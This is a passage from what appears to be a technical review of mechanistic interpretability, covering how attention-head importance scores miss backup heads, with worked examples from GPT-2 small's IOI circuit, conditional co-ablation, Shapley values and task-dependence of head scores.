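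Ye concludes that gradients overvalue the early heads and undervalue the late ones. But for the components Ye considers overvalued, the low scores from single ablation are more misleading than the high gradients, because the model depends on these components as a group. Ablating them together lowered sorting accuracy by 43.8 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 points when ablating them one at a time. In one model, ablating them one at a time slightly raised accuracy on average, while ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

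The paper describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint drop by the average single drop. If the components acted independently, the joint drop would equal the sum of the single drops. The sorting models had an average of 3.5 overvalued heads each. If those were the components removed, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would still be about four times as large.

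It doesn't prove that the heads compensate for each other, though. An answer counts as correct only if every number in the list is right. Two small disturbances could each leave the answer correct but together make it wrong, even if no head changes what it does.

The result may not apply elsewhere, for two reasons. The gradient score measures sensitivity to small changes in the weights, whereas attribution patching also accounts for how far a head's output would move. And Ye leaves pretrained language models to future work.

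### A threshold in use

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, scored heads to reduce the computation a language model needs for long texts. In ordinary attention, each token can draw on every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by compressing the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, but it is worse at retrieving exact details. They converted most heads of Qwen3-1.7B to linear attention and kept full attention for those that seemed to need it.

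They scored the model's 448 heads on retrieving an item, such as a number, hidden in a long text. The procedure has several stages:

1. Replace a head's output with its output on a prompt that contains a different answer, and hold the outputs of all later attention layers fixed. The score is the drop in the logit difference as a share of the gap between the two prompts.
2. Use path patching to find earlier heads that feed the high-scoring ones, and repeat until no new heads appear. This took about two rounds.
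3. Take the larger of a head's two effects and multiply it by the share of five retrieval tests in which the head reaches 0.01.
4. Combine the result with a similar score for general ability, and keep full attention for as many of the top heads as the budget allows.

The first stage measures a direct effect, so later heads can't compensate. In the three-head example, this would give head A full credit, but head B would still score 0.

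The second stage starts from the heads found in the first, so it would miss a head that feeds only B. It could also miss two heads that send A the same signal. If A needs only one of them, they form an OR gate, and corrupting either one alone changes nothing.

The third stage lowers the scores of specialised heads. A head with an effect of 0.05 that reaches the threshold in one test out of five scores 0.01, while a head with an effect of 0.02 that reaches it in all five scores 0.02. A head with an effect of 0.009 in every test scores zero, so the threshold also removes consistently weak heads.

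Averaged over texts of different lengths, 29 heads scored at least 0.01 and 407 scored below 0.005. Tan and colleagues regard the 407 as safe to convert. They tested the ranking by replacing the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with those heads' outputs from the altered prompt. Accuracy collapsed after they replaced about 1% of all heads, but stayed nearly perfect when they replaced the same number of random heads. This shows that the top heads matter and that any backup heads didn't compensate for them. However, some of the damage may have come from the replacement outputs, because they carry information about a wrong answer.

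This test is less informative about the 407 heads that scored below 0.005. Even if no head compensated for another, their scores could add up to twice the gap between the two prompts if each were just under the threshold. The total is probably much smaller, but the threshold alone doesn't rule out one that large.

The converted models give some reason to think that the low-scoring heads matter collectively. With full attention in a quarter of the heads, the model got 98.7% on the simpler retrieval tests with texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With full attention in an eighth, or 56 heads, it got 81.4%, even though 56 is enough to include all 29 critical heads. Tan and colleagues then required at least one full-attention head in every layer, which gave some of the 56 places to lower-scoring heads and raised accuracy to 88.7%. On texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, the same change raised accuracy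 from 58.1% to 81.0%.

The converted heads still do something, and the team trained the model further after each conversion, so these are not clean ablations. But if the scores captured everything that mattered, replacing higher-scoring heads with lower-scoring ones should not have helped.

Missing a dormant backup does little harm when the aim is to save computation, because the model doesn't need B as long as A keeps full attention. The omission becomes a problem if someone later removes A or treats the list of critical heads as a list of everything that can perform the task.

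### Testing the heads below the threshold

Publishing the scores of all heads, with their uncertainty, is better than naming only the heads above a threshold. Even a rough summary of the scores helps. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, 12 heads scored between 0.005 and 0.01, so halving the threshold from 0.01 would add only those heads to the 29 critical ones. The sum of the scores below the threshold is also worth reporting, because many small contributions can add up to a large one.

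Varying the threshold shows whether a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice. Ye repeated the count of mismatched heads with cut-offs of four and eight places instead of six. With a cut-off of four, the number of overvalued second-layer heads rose from 21 to 24, and the number of undervalued last-layer heads rose from 17 to 21. With a cut-off of eight, the numbers fell to 18 and 13. The pattern was the same each time. However, this check can't reveal a dormant backup, whose score is zero at every threshold.

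The most informative check is to ablate all the discarded heads together. If $D$ is the set of discarded heads and $F$ is the average logit difference, the damage that the single-head scores failed to predict is

$$\big[F(M) - F(M \setminus D)\big] - \sum_{h \in D}\big[F(M) - F(M \setminus \{h\})\big]$$

For A, B and C, this is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

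The result depends on which heads are in the group. With a threshold of 0.1, A stays in the model and the discarded group contains only B and C. Removing those two doesn't lower the logit difference. This justifies pruning B and C if A is kept, but it doesn't show that B is irrelevant. To check that, the researcher also has to remove the heads above the threshold. Without A the logit difference is 2.8, although A's direct effect of 2 implies that only 1 should be left. The extra 1.8 must come from elsewhere in the model.

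If ablating the group does unexpected damage, the next step is to find the heads responsible. Splitting the group in half and testing each half can fail, because A and B may end up in different halves. The damage would then be 0.2 from ablating one half and zero from ablating the other.

An alternative is to leave the whole group ablated and restore one head at a time. With A, B and C all ablated, the logit difference is 1. Restoring A adds 2, restoring B adds 1.8, and restoring C adds nothing. This distinguishes B from C even if we don't know that B backs up A, and it takes only one run per head for each prompt. It works for the same reason that restoration finds the inputs of an OR gate. It also has the same weakness with AND gates, because two heads that only have an effect together will both appear useless. It can also miss a backup that depends on another head in the group, so a score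 of zero is weaker evidence that a head is unimportant when the group is larger.

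## What a score from a single task leaves out

Restoring discarded heads one at a time can reveal a backup, but only on the task the researcher measures. Every importance score depends on a behaviour, a set of prompts that represent it, and a metric. For the IOI circuit, the behaviour was picking the person who receives something, the prompts came from 15 templates, and the metric was the logit difference. Changing any of these can change which heads rank highest.

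### Prompts that repeat both names

GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" partly by detecting that "John" occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues expected a second "Mary" to cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
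|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra "John" | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control prompts gave slightly better results than the originals, so the extra sentence alone doesn't lower performance. Repeating the right name does, as the account of the circuit predicts. But the result doesn't fit the simplest version of that account, in which the model discards every name that occurs twice. The model would then have no name left and would have to guess, yet it still preferred the right name on 76.6% of the prompts that repeat it.

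This test measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show which heads caused the errors. But Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which could not happen in the prompts they had used to find the circuit. They also admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit alone on similar prompts. With one extra "Mary", the full model's logit difference was 2.12 and the circuit's was 2.72. With two, the model's fell to 1.23, but the circuit's was 3.17. (One extra "Mary" had already brought Wang and colleagues' figure down to 1.23, probably because the two teams used different templates.)

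The circuit outperforms the model because researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. The original prompts repeat only "John", so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". The ablation therefore removes the misleading evidence from the extra mentions of "Mary".

The team then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 connections added to the original 110 for each extra "Mary". With these connections, the circuit's logit difference for one extra "Mary" fell to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. The new prompts therefore changed the model's performance and the connections between heads, but not the list of heads. However, the search left the name movers in place, so it can't show whether the same heads act as backups on these prompts.

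### Name order and wording

On ordinary IOI prompts, the order of the names can change which heads contribute. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier outputs made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names, and the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

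Name mover 9.9 took part in both of the GPT-2 groups but received different signals. When the right name came second, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair. This signal can't identify a name that comes first, and there the model relied on more general cues. If a head matters for only one order, averaging over both orders halves its score. (A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.)

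*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates also produce different circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. It concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

This may be too pessimistic, because two circuits can look different and still work on each other's prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared prompts that differed only in how common their tokens were. Circuits from one set of prompts transferred to the other with an efficiency of 0.81 to 0.99, where 1 is roughly full transfer. The researchers also trained six models on a task where one cue token meant the answer had to be found in the prompt and another meant it had to be recalled from a memorised table. Transfer between these two routes was about zero.

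Sampling noise can also make circuits look different. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions for rating tasks and traced the circuits again. In one case, the 200 strongest connections before and after rewording overlapped by 75%. Circuits from two random halves of the same prompts overlapped by only 65 to 70%, so the rewording had no visible effect beyond noise. A claim that two sets of prompts use different heads needs the same random-half baseline.

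### The same heads in another behaviour

Induction heads are known for continuing repeated text, but in the IOI task they help signal where the first "John" is. Continuing the text would only raise the logit of "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help the model choose between the names.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Outputs with the wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as altering the S-inhibition heads directly, while outputs with a different name but the same position did less than 8% as much. A test on repeated text would therefore identify some of these heads as important but give the wrong idea of what they do in the IOI task.

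Changing the task can also change which heads matter. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the IOI and Colored Objects tasks in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. Each Colored Objects prompt lists three objects with their colours, and the model has to name the colour of one of them. It always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

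In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly between these two steps, where the IOI task uses inhibition heads to turn attention away from the wrong name, and Colored Objects uses heads that pass on which object the question is about. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, four only in the IOI circuit, and three only in the Colored Objects circuit.

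Three of the four IOI-only heads were inhibition heads. They were slightly harmful on Colored Objects, where patching them improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%, so a threshold on that task would discard them. But when Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%. It reached 93.7% when they also did this with the fourth head, a negative mover.

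The researchers had to tell the heads which colours were wrong, so the gain doesn't mean that GPT-2 medium could do this by itself. But it does show that heads with no useful effect on a task may still be able to contribute to it. As expected from the IOI circuit, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours.

Other pairs of tasks overlapped less. A circuit for choosing a year later than a given one had 18 components, three of which were also in the IOI circuit. In larger models, the team compared only the ten most important heads for each task. IOI and Colored Objects shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of GPT-2 XL's top ten IOI heads still acted as mover heads on Colored Objects, even though they weren't in the top ten for that task. Comparing only the top heads can therefore miss heads that do the same job on both tasks.

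Later work has not produced a general rule about whether heads are reused across tasks. *Failure by Interference* (2025) split bracket closing in code into four sub-tasks and found some heads that worked on all four, some that worked on three and some that worked on none. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews several studies of reuse and advises against assuming that reuse will either occur or fail in a new setting.

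### Another checkpoint or a larger model

A head's score also depends on when in training it is measured. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during training on 300 billion tokens.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost this function near the end of training, as head 11.0 began to perform it more strongly.

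The overall method for the IOI task was more stable than the roles of individual heads. For each step, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads of the expected type and divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could have contributed. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and it did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The team thinks self-repair may help keep performance stable during such changes, but did not test this.

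A list of head numbers may therefore go out of date while the description of the circuit remains correct. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. These results come from one model family and from tasks that small models can do, and more complex tasks may allow a greater variety of methods.

Even the sign of a score can differ between models. In GPT-2 small, the heads that suppress copying on ordinary text lower the logit of the correct name in the IOI task. In the Pythia models, similar heads help, because they mostly lower the logit of the repeated name, which is the incorrect one. The negative mover in GPT-2 medium also lowers the incorrect name's logit, and Merullo and colleagues found that it had the largest direct effect of any head on the IOI task.

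### Two metrics for in-context learning

Models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Some researchers had attributed this ability to induction heads and others to function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of a task such as "give the opposite of this word". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

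Each head received two scores. The induction score is the share of its attention that the head puts on the token to be copied when a random sequence repeats. The function-vector score uses prompts in which the answers in the example pairs are shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task. It measures how much replacing the head's output with its average output on correct examples restores the right answer.

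The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and they overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the scores were related, since the top heads on one typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore remove some function-vector heads as well.

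To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated up to 20% of heads, starting with the highest-ranked on one score, while keeping the top 2% on the other. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. They then measured in-context learning in two ways.

The first metric was accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, even with the top induction heads left in place. Ablating induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads lowered it only a little, and in models with more than a billion parameters the effect was about the same as that of ablating random heads. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally.

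The second metric came from earlier work on induction heads. It measures how much better the model predicts text when it has seen more of it:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. By this metric, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The most important type of head therefore depended on which definition of in-context learning the researchers used.

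The second metric can also improve when the model gets worse. Suppose the losses are 3.5 and 3.0, a difference of 0.5. If an ablation raises them to 4.0 and 3.2, the model predicts both tokens less well, but the difference rises to 0.8. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that ablating most heads other than induction heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning. The paper attributes this to the damaged model leaving more tokens for in-context learning to predict.

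Few-shot accuracy is the better metric for the ability to learn a task from examples. Ablating induction heads has only a small effect on it, but they may still contribute, because the remaining function-vector heads may have compensated. Induction heads may also matter earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, around the time that few-shot accuracy started to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and many of them started out as induction heads.

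### Average or maximum

A natural response to all this is to score heads on several tasks and combine the results. Yin and Steinhardt did this for function-vector heads by averaging each head's score over 26 tasks. But an average favours heads that do a little everywhere over heads that matter a lot for one task. Here are three heads scored on ten tasks:

| Head | Score on task 1 | Score on each of the other nine | Average | Maximum |
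|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Generalist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, averaging the scores keeps the generalist and discards the specialist, even though task 1 depends heavily on the specialist. With nine tasks, the specialist's average would be exactly 0.1, just enough to pass. Adding a tenth task on which the specialist does nothing lowers its average below the threshold. Using the maximum score instead keeps the specialist however many tasks there are.

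The specialist is a task-specific head as defined in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), because removing it badly hurts one task and hardly affects unrelated ones. HydraHead's method multiplies a head's effect by the share of retrieval tests the head passes, which also lowers the scores of such heads.

The maximum is more sensitive to noise. With a standard error of 0.05, about 3 of 144 irrelevant heads would exceed 0.1 by chance on one task. If the errors on ten tasks are independent, about 30 would exceed 0.1 on at least one task. Raising the threshold to about 0.14 reduces that number to about 3 and still keeps the specialist. Another option is to measure the selected heads again on new prompts.

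The scores also need a common scale before anyone takes the maximum, or the task with the largest scores will determine the ranking. One way is to divide each patching effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs.

*CASS* (2026), a method for merging models, compares a head's contribution to each task with the head's average over all tasks. This helps find specialist heads, but a head that contributed 0.9 to every task would get a selectivity score of zero, which would be a poor reason to discard it. Publishing the scores for each task avoids this problem because readers can combine them to suit their purpose.

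### Backups that no task reveals

Scoring heads on more tasks reveals a backup head only if it acts as a primary head on at least one of them. Suppose head B contributes nothing as long as head A works. If A works on all ten tasks being scored, B scores zero on each, so its average and maximum scores are also zero.

Scoring B on a similar task is unlikely to help. If a model uses the same mover heads for names and colours, as GPT-2 medium largely does, the heads that back them up may stay dormant on both tasks. A very different task is more likely to use B as a primary head. A high score there makes B worth investigating, but it doesn't show that B would replace A on the original task. To test that, a researcher has to remove A and score B again on the original prompts.

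## Scoring heads after other heads have been removed

In the three-head example, head B matters only after head A is removed, and head C never matters. A researcher can therefore find B by measuring the effect of every other head with A present and with A removed, and looking for heads whose effect grows. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this idea into a general procedure and tests it on the backup name movers of GPT-2 small.

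### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a primary set, the heads whose loss other heads may make up for. In the main experiment, this set is the three name movers. The remaining steps are mechanical:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits.
2. Ablate each remaining head alone and record how the logits change from step 1.
3. Ablate the whole primary set at once and record the logits.
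4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each remaining head in turn, and record how the logits change from step 3.
5. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits and $z_T$ the logits after ablating a set of heads $T$. The ordinary effect of head $u$ and its conditional effect, given the primary set $S$, are

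$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth from one to the other:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits across all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to specify a right and a wrong answer. On each prompt, it is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. The procedure then averages this variance over the prompts.

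The variance of the logit changes is unaffected by a shift that is equal for all tokens. This is useful because such a shift doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of 0.5. If an ablation lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2 and doesn't change the logit of "John", each change is 1 away from their average, so the variance is 1. If it lowers both logits by 2, the variance is 0.

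Squaring discards the sign, so a head that becomes more harmful can score as high as one that becomes more helpful, and a head that switches from quite harmful to slightly helpful can get a negative score.

The example is simpler if the output is the logit difference. The table adds a head D, which always supplies the 1 that comes from other parts of the model.

| Head | Effect with A present | Effect with A removed | Growth |
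|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Head D shows why the procedure subtracts the ordinary effect. D's conditional effect is more than half of B's, even though it is unrelated to the loss of A.

If the researcher had chosen B as the primary set, A's effect would also have grown by 1.8, from 0.2 to 2. Growth shows that two heads can stand in for each other, but not which one normally performs the task. If the researcher had chosen C, no head's effect would have grown.

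### Why one removal captures every interaction

The interaction between two heads is the drop from removing both, minus the sum of the drops from removing each alone. For A and B this is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.8, which equals the growth in either head's score after the other is removed.

Three or more heads can also interact when the primary set is larger. Suppose A is two heads, A1 and A2, which supply 1 each. B supplies nothing until both are removed, and then it supplies 1.8.

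| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| A1, or A2 | 1 |
| B | 0 |
| A1 and B, or A2 and B | 1 |
| A1 and A2 | 0.2 |
| All three | 2.0 |

The interaction between A1 and B is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, as is the interaction between A2 and B, so a search through all pairs would not reveal that B is a backup. The three-way interaction is the joint drop minus the single drops, which add up to 2, and minus the pair interactions, which add up to −1.8. This gives 2.0 − 2 + 1.8 = 1.8. Conditional co-ablation finds B because it removes A1 and A2 together, and the effect of then removing B is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8.

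In general, we can write the effect of ablating any set of heads as a sum of interactions $I_T$, one for each non-empty subset $T$ (for a single head, $I$ is just its own effect). The change in a head's effect is then

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

The effect of ablating $S$ and $u$ together is the sum of the terms for all subsets of $S \cup \{u\}$, and the effect of ablating $S$ alone is the sum for the subsets that don't contain $u$. Subtracting the effect of ablating $S$ and then $u$'s own effect from the joint effect leaves only $u$'s interactions with one or more primary heads. With three name movers, there are seven of these interactions for each head $u$: three pairs, three triples and one group of four.

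The procedure doesn't measure the seven terms separately, so it can't distinguish between combinations that give the same total. For example, if B supplied 1.8 whenever A1, A2 or both were missing, its two pair interactions would be 1.8 each and the three-way interaction would be −1.8, which still gives a total of 1.8.

In GPT-2 small, the higher-order interactions add little accuracy. A score built only from pair interactions recovered the backup heads with an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the full procedure. Excluding the intact run, the pair-only score needed 567 runs per prompt and the full procedure needed 283. The saving in computation is therefore a better reason to remove the whole set at once than the small gain in accuracy.

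### Recovering the backups in GPT-2 small

The three name movers contribute 2.52 directly to the logit difference, yet removing them lowers the difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight documented backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16, slightly more than the backups' 1.11. So about half of the repair comes from heads that aren't on the list of backups, presumably including the negative name movers. The benchmark still counts a method as wrong if it ranks any of these heads above a listed backup.

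Ranking heads by growth gives an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for GradDrop, the best of the scores that rely on ablations or gradients in the intact model. The average precision is 0.557, compared with 0.098. Four of the eight backups are among the eight highest-ranked heads, and six are among the top 20.

An earlier version of the paper gave AUCs of 0.91 for conditional co-ablation and 0.82 for GradDrop, a lead of 0.09. The lead has since grown to 0.28, mostly because GradDrop's score fell, so the size of the lead seems to depend a lot on the set-up.

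GradDrop also had no information about which heads were the name movers. A fairer comparison gives every method the same primary set:

| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Growth between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, whichever score we use. The paper doesn't emphasise that attribution patching does nearly as well with four passes per prompt (one forward and one backward in each state) instead of 283 runs, though it requires a right and a wrong answer. In a very large model, it would make sense to start with attribution patching and ablate only the heads it ranks highest.

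The ranking depends on removing the right heads. As a control, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in layer, the damage caused by removing them, and the size of the change in the logits. Using these as the primary sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Using the S-inhibition heads gave 0.69, although removing them did much more damage than removing the name movers.

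Including a wrong head in the primary set is worse than leaving out a right one. With only one name mover in the primary set, the AUC was 0.94, and with two it was 0.97. Adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A researcher who is unsure about a head should therefore probably leave it out.

Rescaling by the normalisation layers does not explain the result. When the researchers held every normalisation divisor at its value in the intact model, the AUC rose to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero.

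To test whether the selected heads help compensate for missing name movers, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and an average of 0.27 for eight random heads. Holding GradDrop's top eight lowered it by 1.36, though none of them is a documented backup. A large drop shows that a group of heads helps to compensate, but not that the group consists of backup heads.

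When the researchers turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the average effect of ablating a backup head rose in nearly equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.104. This fits the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues describe, but the increase could mean either that a head is taking over or that it is opposing less.

### Weak points in the evidence

Several simpler scores do about as well on this benchmark. Scoring heads by how much attention they pay to "Mary" from the final position gives an AUC of 0.96 without any ablation. Scoring them by how closely the size of their output tracks the size of the name movers' output across prompts gives an AUC of 0.93.

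But all eight backups are in the last three layers, so a score can do well just by favouring late heads. Among heads in those layers alone, these two scores fell to 0.79 and 0.78, while conditional co-ablation still reached 0.91. This comparison is better evidence for the method than the headline AUC.

A task-specific measure did better on the full set of heads, with an AUC of 0.971. It ranks heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changes when the name movers are removed. Its better result isn't surprising, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effects after the same removal. Conditional co-ablation measures something different, but it also benefits from labels that came from a removal test.

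To check for this circularity, the researchers made a second list without removing any heads. They selected five heads that attend to "Mary" and copy names but have weak direct contributions in the intact model. Three of the five were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation recovered the new list with an AUC of 0.983, while single ablation scored 0.444. This makes the result more convincing for backups that resemble name movers, but it is weaker evidence about heads such as 11.2, which mostly copies "John" in the intact model.

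Completing the circuit gave mixed results. The researchers compared how much the circuit and the full model each lost when the name movers were removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups, by 0.30 when it included the documented backups, and by 0.24 when it instead included the eight heads with the most growth.

The conditional effect without the subtraction, a simpler score, narrowed the gap further, to 0.18. But that score is much worse at finding the documented backups, and holding its top eight heads at their intact outputs lowered performance by only 0.03. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads. The test also covers only one removal, not the mixed sets on which the IOI circuit did worst.

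In another test, the researchers removed the name movers together with the eight selected heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit differences on individual prompts were 0.99 apart on average. *Conditional Co-Ablation* calls this a close match, but random sets of eight were only slightly further apart, at 1.24. The full output distributions were better evidence of a match, with a divergence of 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

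The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms. The researchers removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads, and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair by holding it at its intact output. The rank correlation between this contribution and the growth score averaged 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). It was about 0.20 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. These figures give little reason to trust the score for S-inhibition and duplicate-token heads. However, a correlation over all heads can be low even if the top of the ranking is good, because most heads repair almost nothing and their order is mostly noise.

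The researchers also tried the method on induction heads in eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads. In every model, choosing the ten by growth did more damage than choosing them at random, 6.7 times as much on average. But GradDrop, which used only the intact model, averaged 6.9 times as much. This may be because there were few backups to find. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models don't compensate for lost induction heads.

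Finally, the researcher must supply the primary set. In the earlier version of the paper, the AUC was at most 0.60 when the method had to choose its own set. Someone studying a new behaviour would first need another way to find the main heads, and if they miss one, its backups may stay dormant.

### Other ways to find what single scores miss

The alternatives differ in how much computation they take and which heads they miss. The table gives the number of runs each one takes per prompt in GPT-2 small, excluding the intact run.

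| Method | Runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 | backups for heads outside the primary set |
| Ablating every head and every pair | 10,440 | backups that respond only when several heads are gone |
| Shapley values | 144 for each random order | the difference between a backup and a steady contributor |
| Corrupting and restoring each head | 289 | dormant backups |
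| Grouping heads that are active together, then ablating a group | 6 for each group | backups that aren't active with the primary heads |
| Grouping heads by their weights, then ablating a group | at least 1 for each group | heads that do the same job without communicating |

Testing every pair of heads doesn't require a primary set, but the number of runs grows much faster with the size of the model. For a model with 5,120 heads, conditional co-ablation with three primary heads takes 10,235 runs per prompt, while there are about 13.1 million pairs to test. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the whole conditional co-ablation procedure took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

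#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. An attention head's Shapley value is the drop in model performance caused by removing it, averaged over every possible order of removing the heads one at a time.

In the three-head example, removing A first causes a drop of 0.2, and removing it after B causes a drop of 2. A's Shapley value is therefore (0.2 + 2)/2 = 1.1. For B, the drops are 0 and 1.8, which gives 0.9. C's value is 0. The values add up to the joint drop of 2.0, and both A and B get credit without anyone having to choose a primary set.

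However, a head that always supplied 0.9 would have the same Shapley value as B. The average also includes states in which most of the model has been removed, where a head's effect may have little to do with its normal role. GPT-2 small has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads, so a researcher would have to estimate the average from random orders. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies the same kind of average to neurons.

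#### Interactions hidden in patching

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary patching already contains an interaction term. The interaction between a head and the rest of the model is the loss from corrupting the head in an otherwise normal run, minus the gain from restoring it in a corrupted run. A negative value means that the head matters less when everything else works, as we would expect if something can replace it, while a positive value means that the head depends on the others.

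In GPT-2 small, corrupting name mover 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 0.29, while restoring it raises the difference by 2.58. The interaction is therefore about −2.28. The head ranks first when heads are scored by restoring them and twelfth when they are scored by corrupting them. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have a larger effect when corrupted than when restored. Restoring any of them alone does almost nothing, because they depend on later heads and on a repeated name in the prompt.

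This shows which heads are replaceable, but not which heads would replace them. In the three-head example, A's interaction is 0.2 − 2 = −1.8. B's interaction is 0, the same as C's, because B's saved output contains nothing to restore.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small show the same problem. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07 with the rest of the model, yet its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, which a score based on the squared logit difference would count as a decrease. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found these changes only by ablating the name movers as a group.

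Three of the backups that most resemble name movers, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, barely changed after that removal, so in the strict sense they aren't backups for the name movers. This seems to conflict with the high AUC of conditional co-ablation, which is calculated with all three as correct answers. But the two papers use different replacement outputs, and one measures only the logit difference while the other measures the whole output. These heads may interact with the name movers mainly through other tokens.

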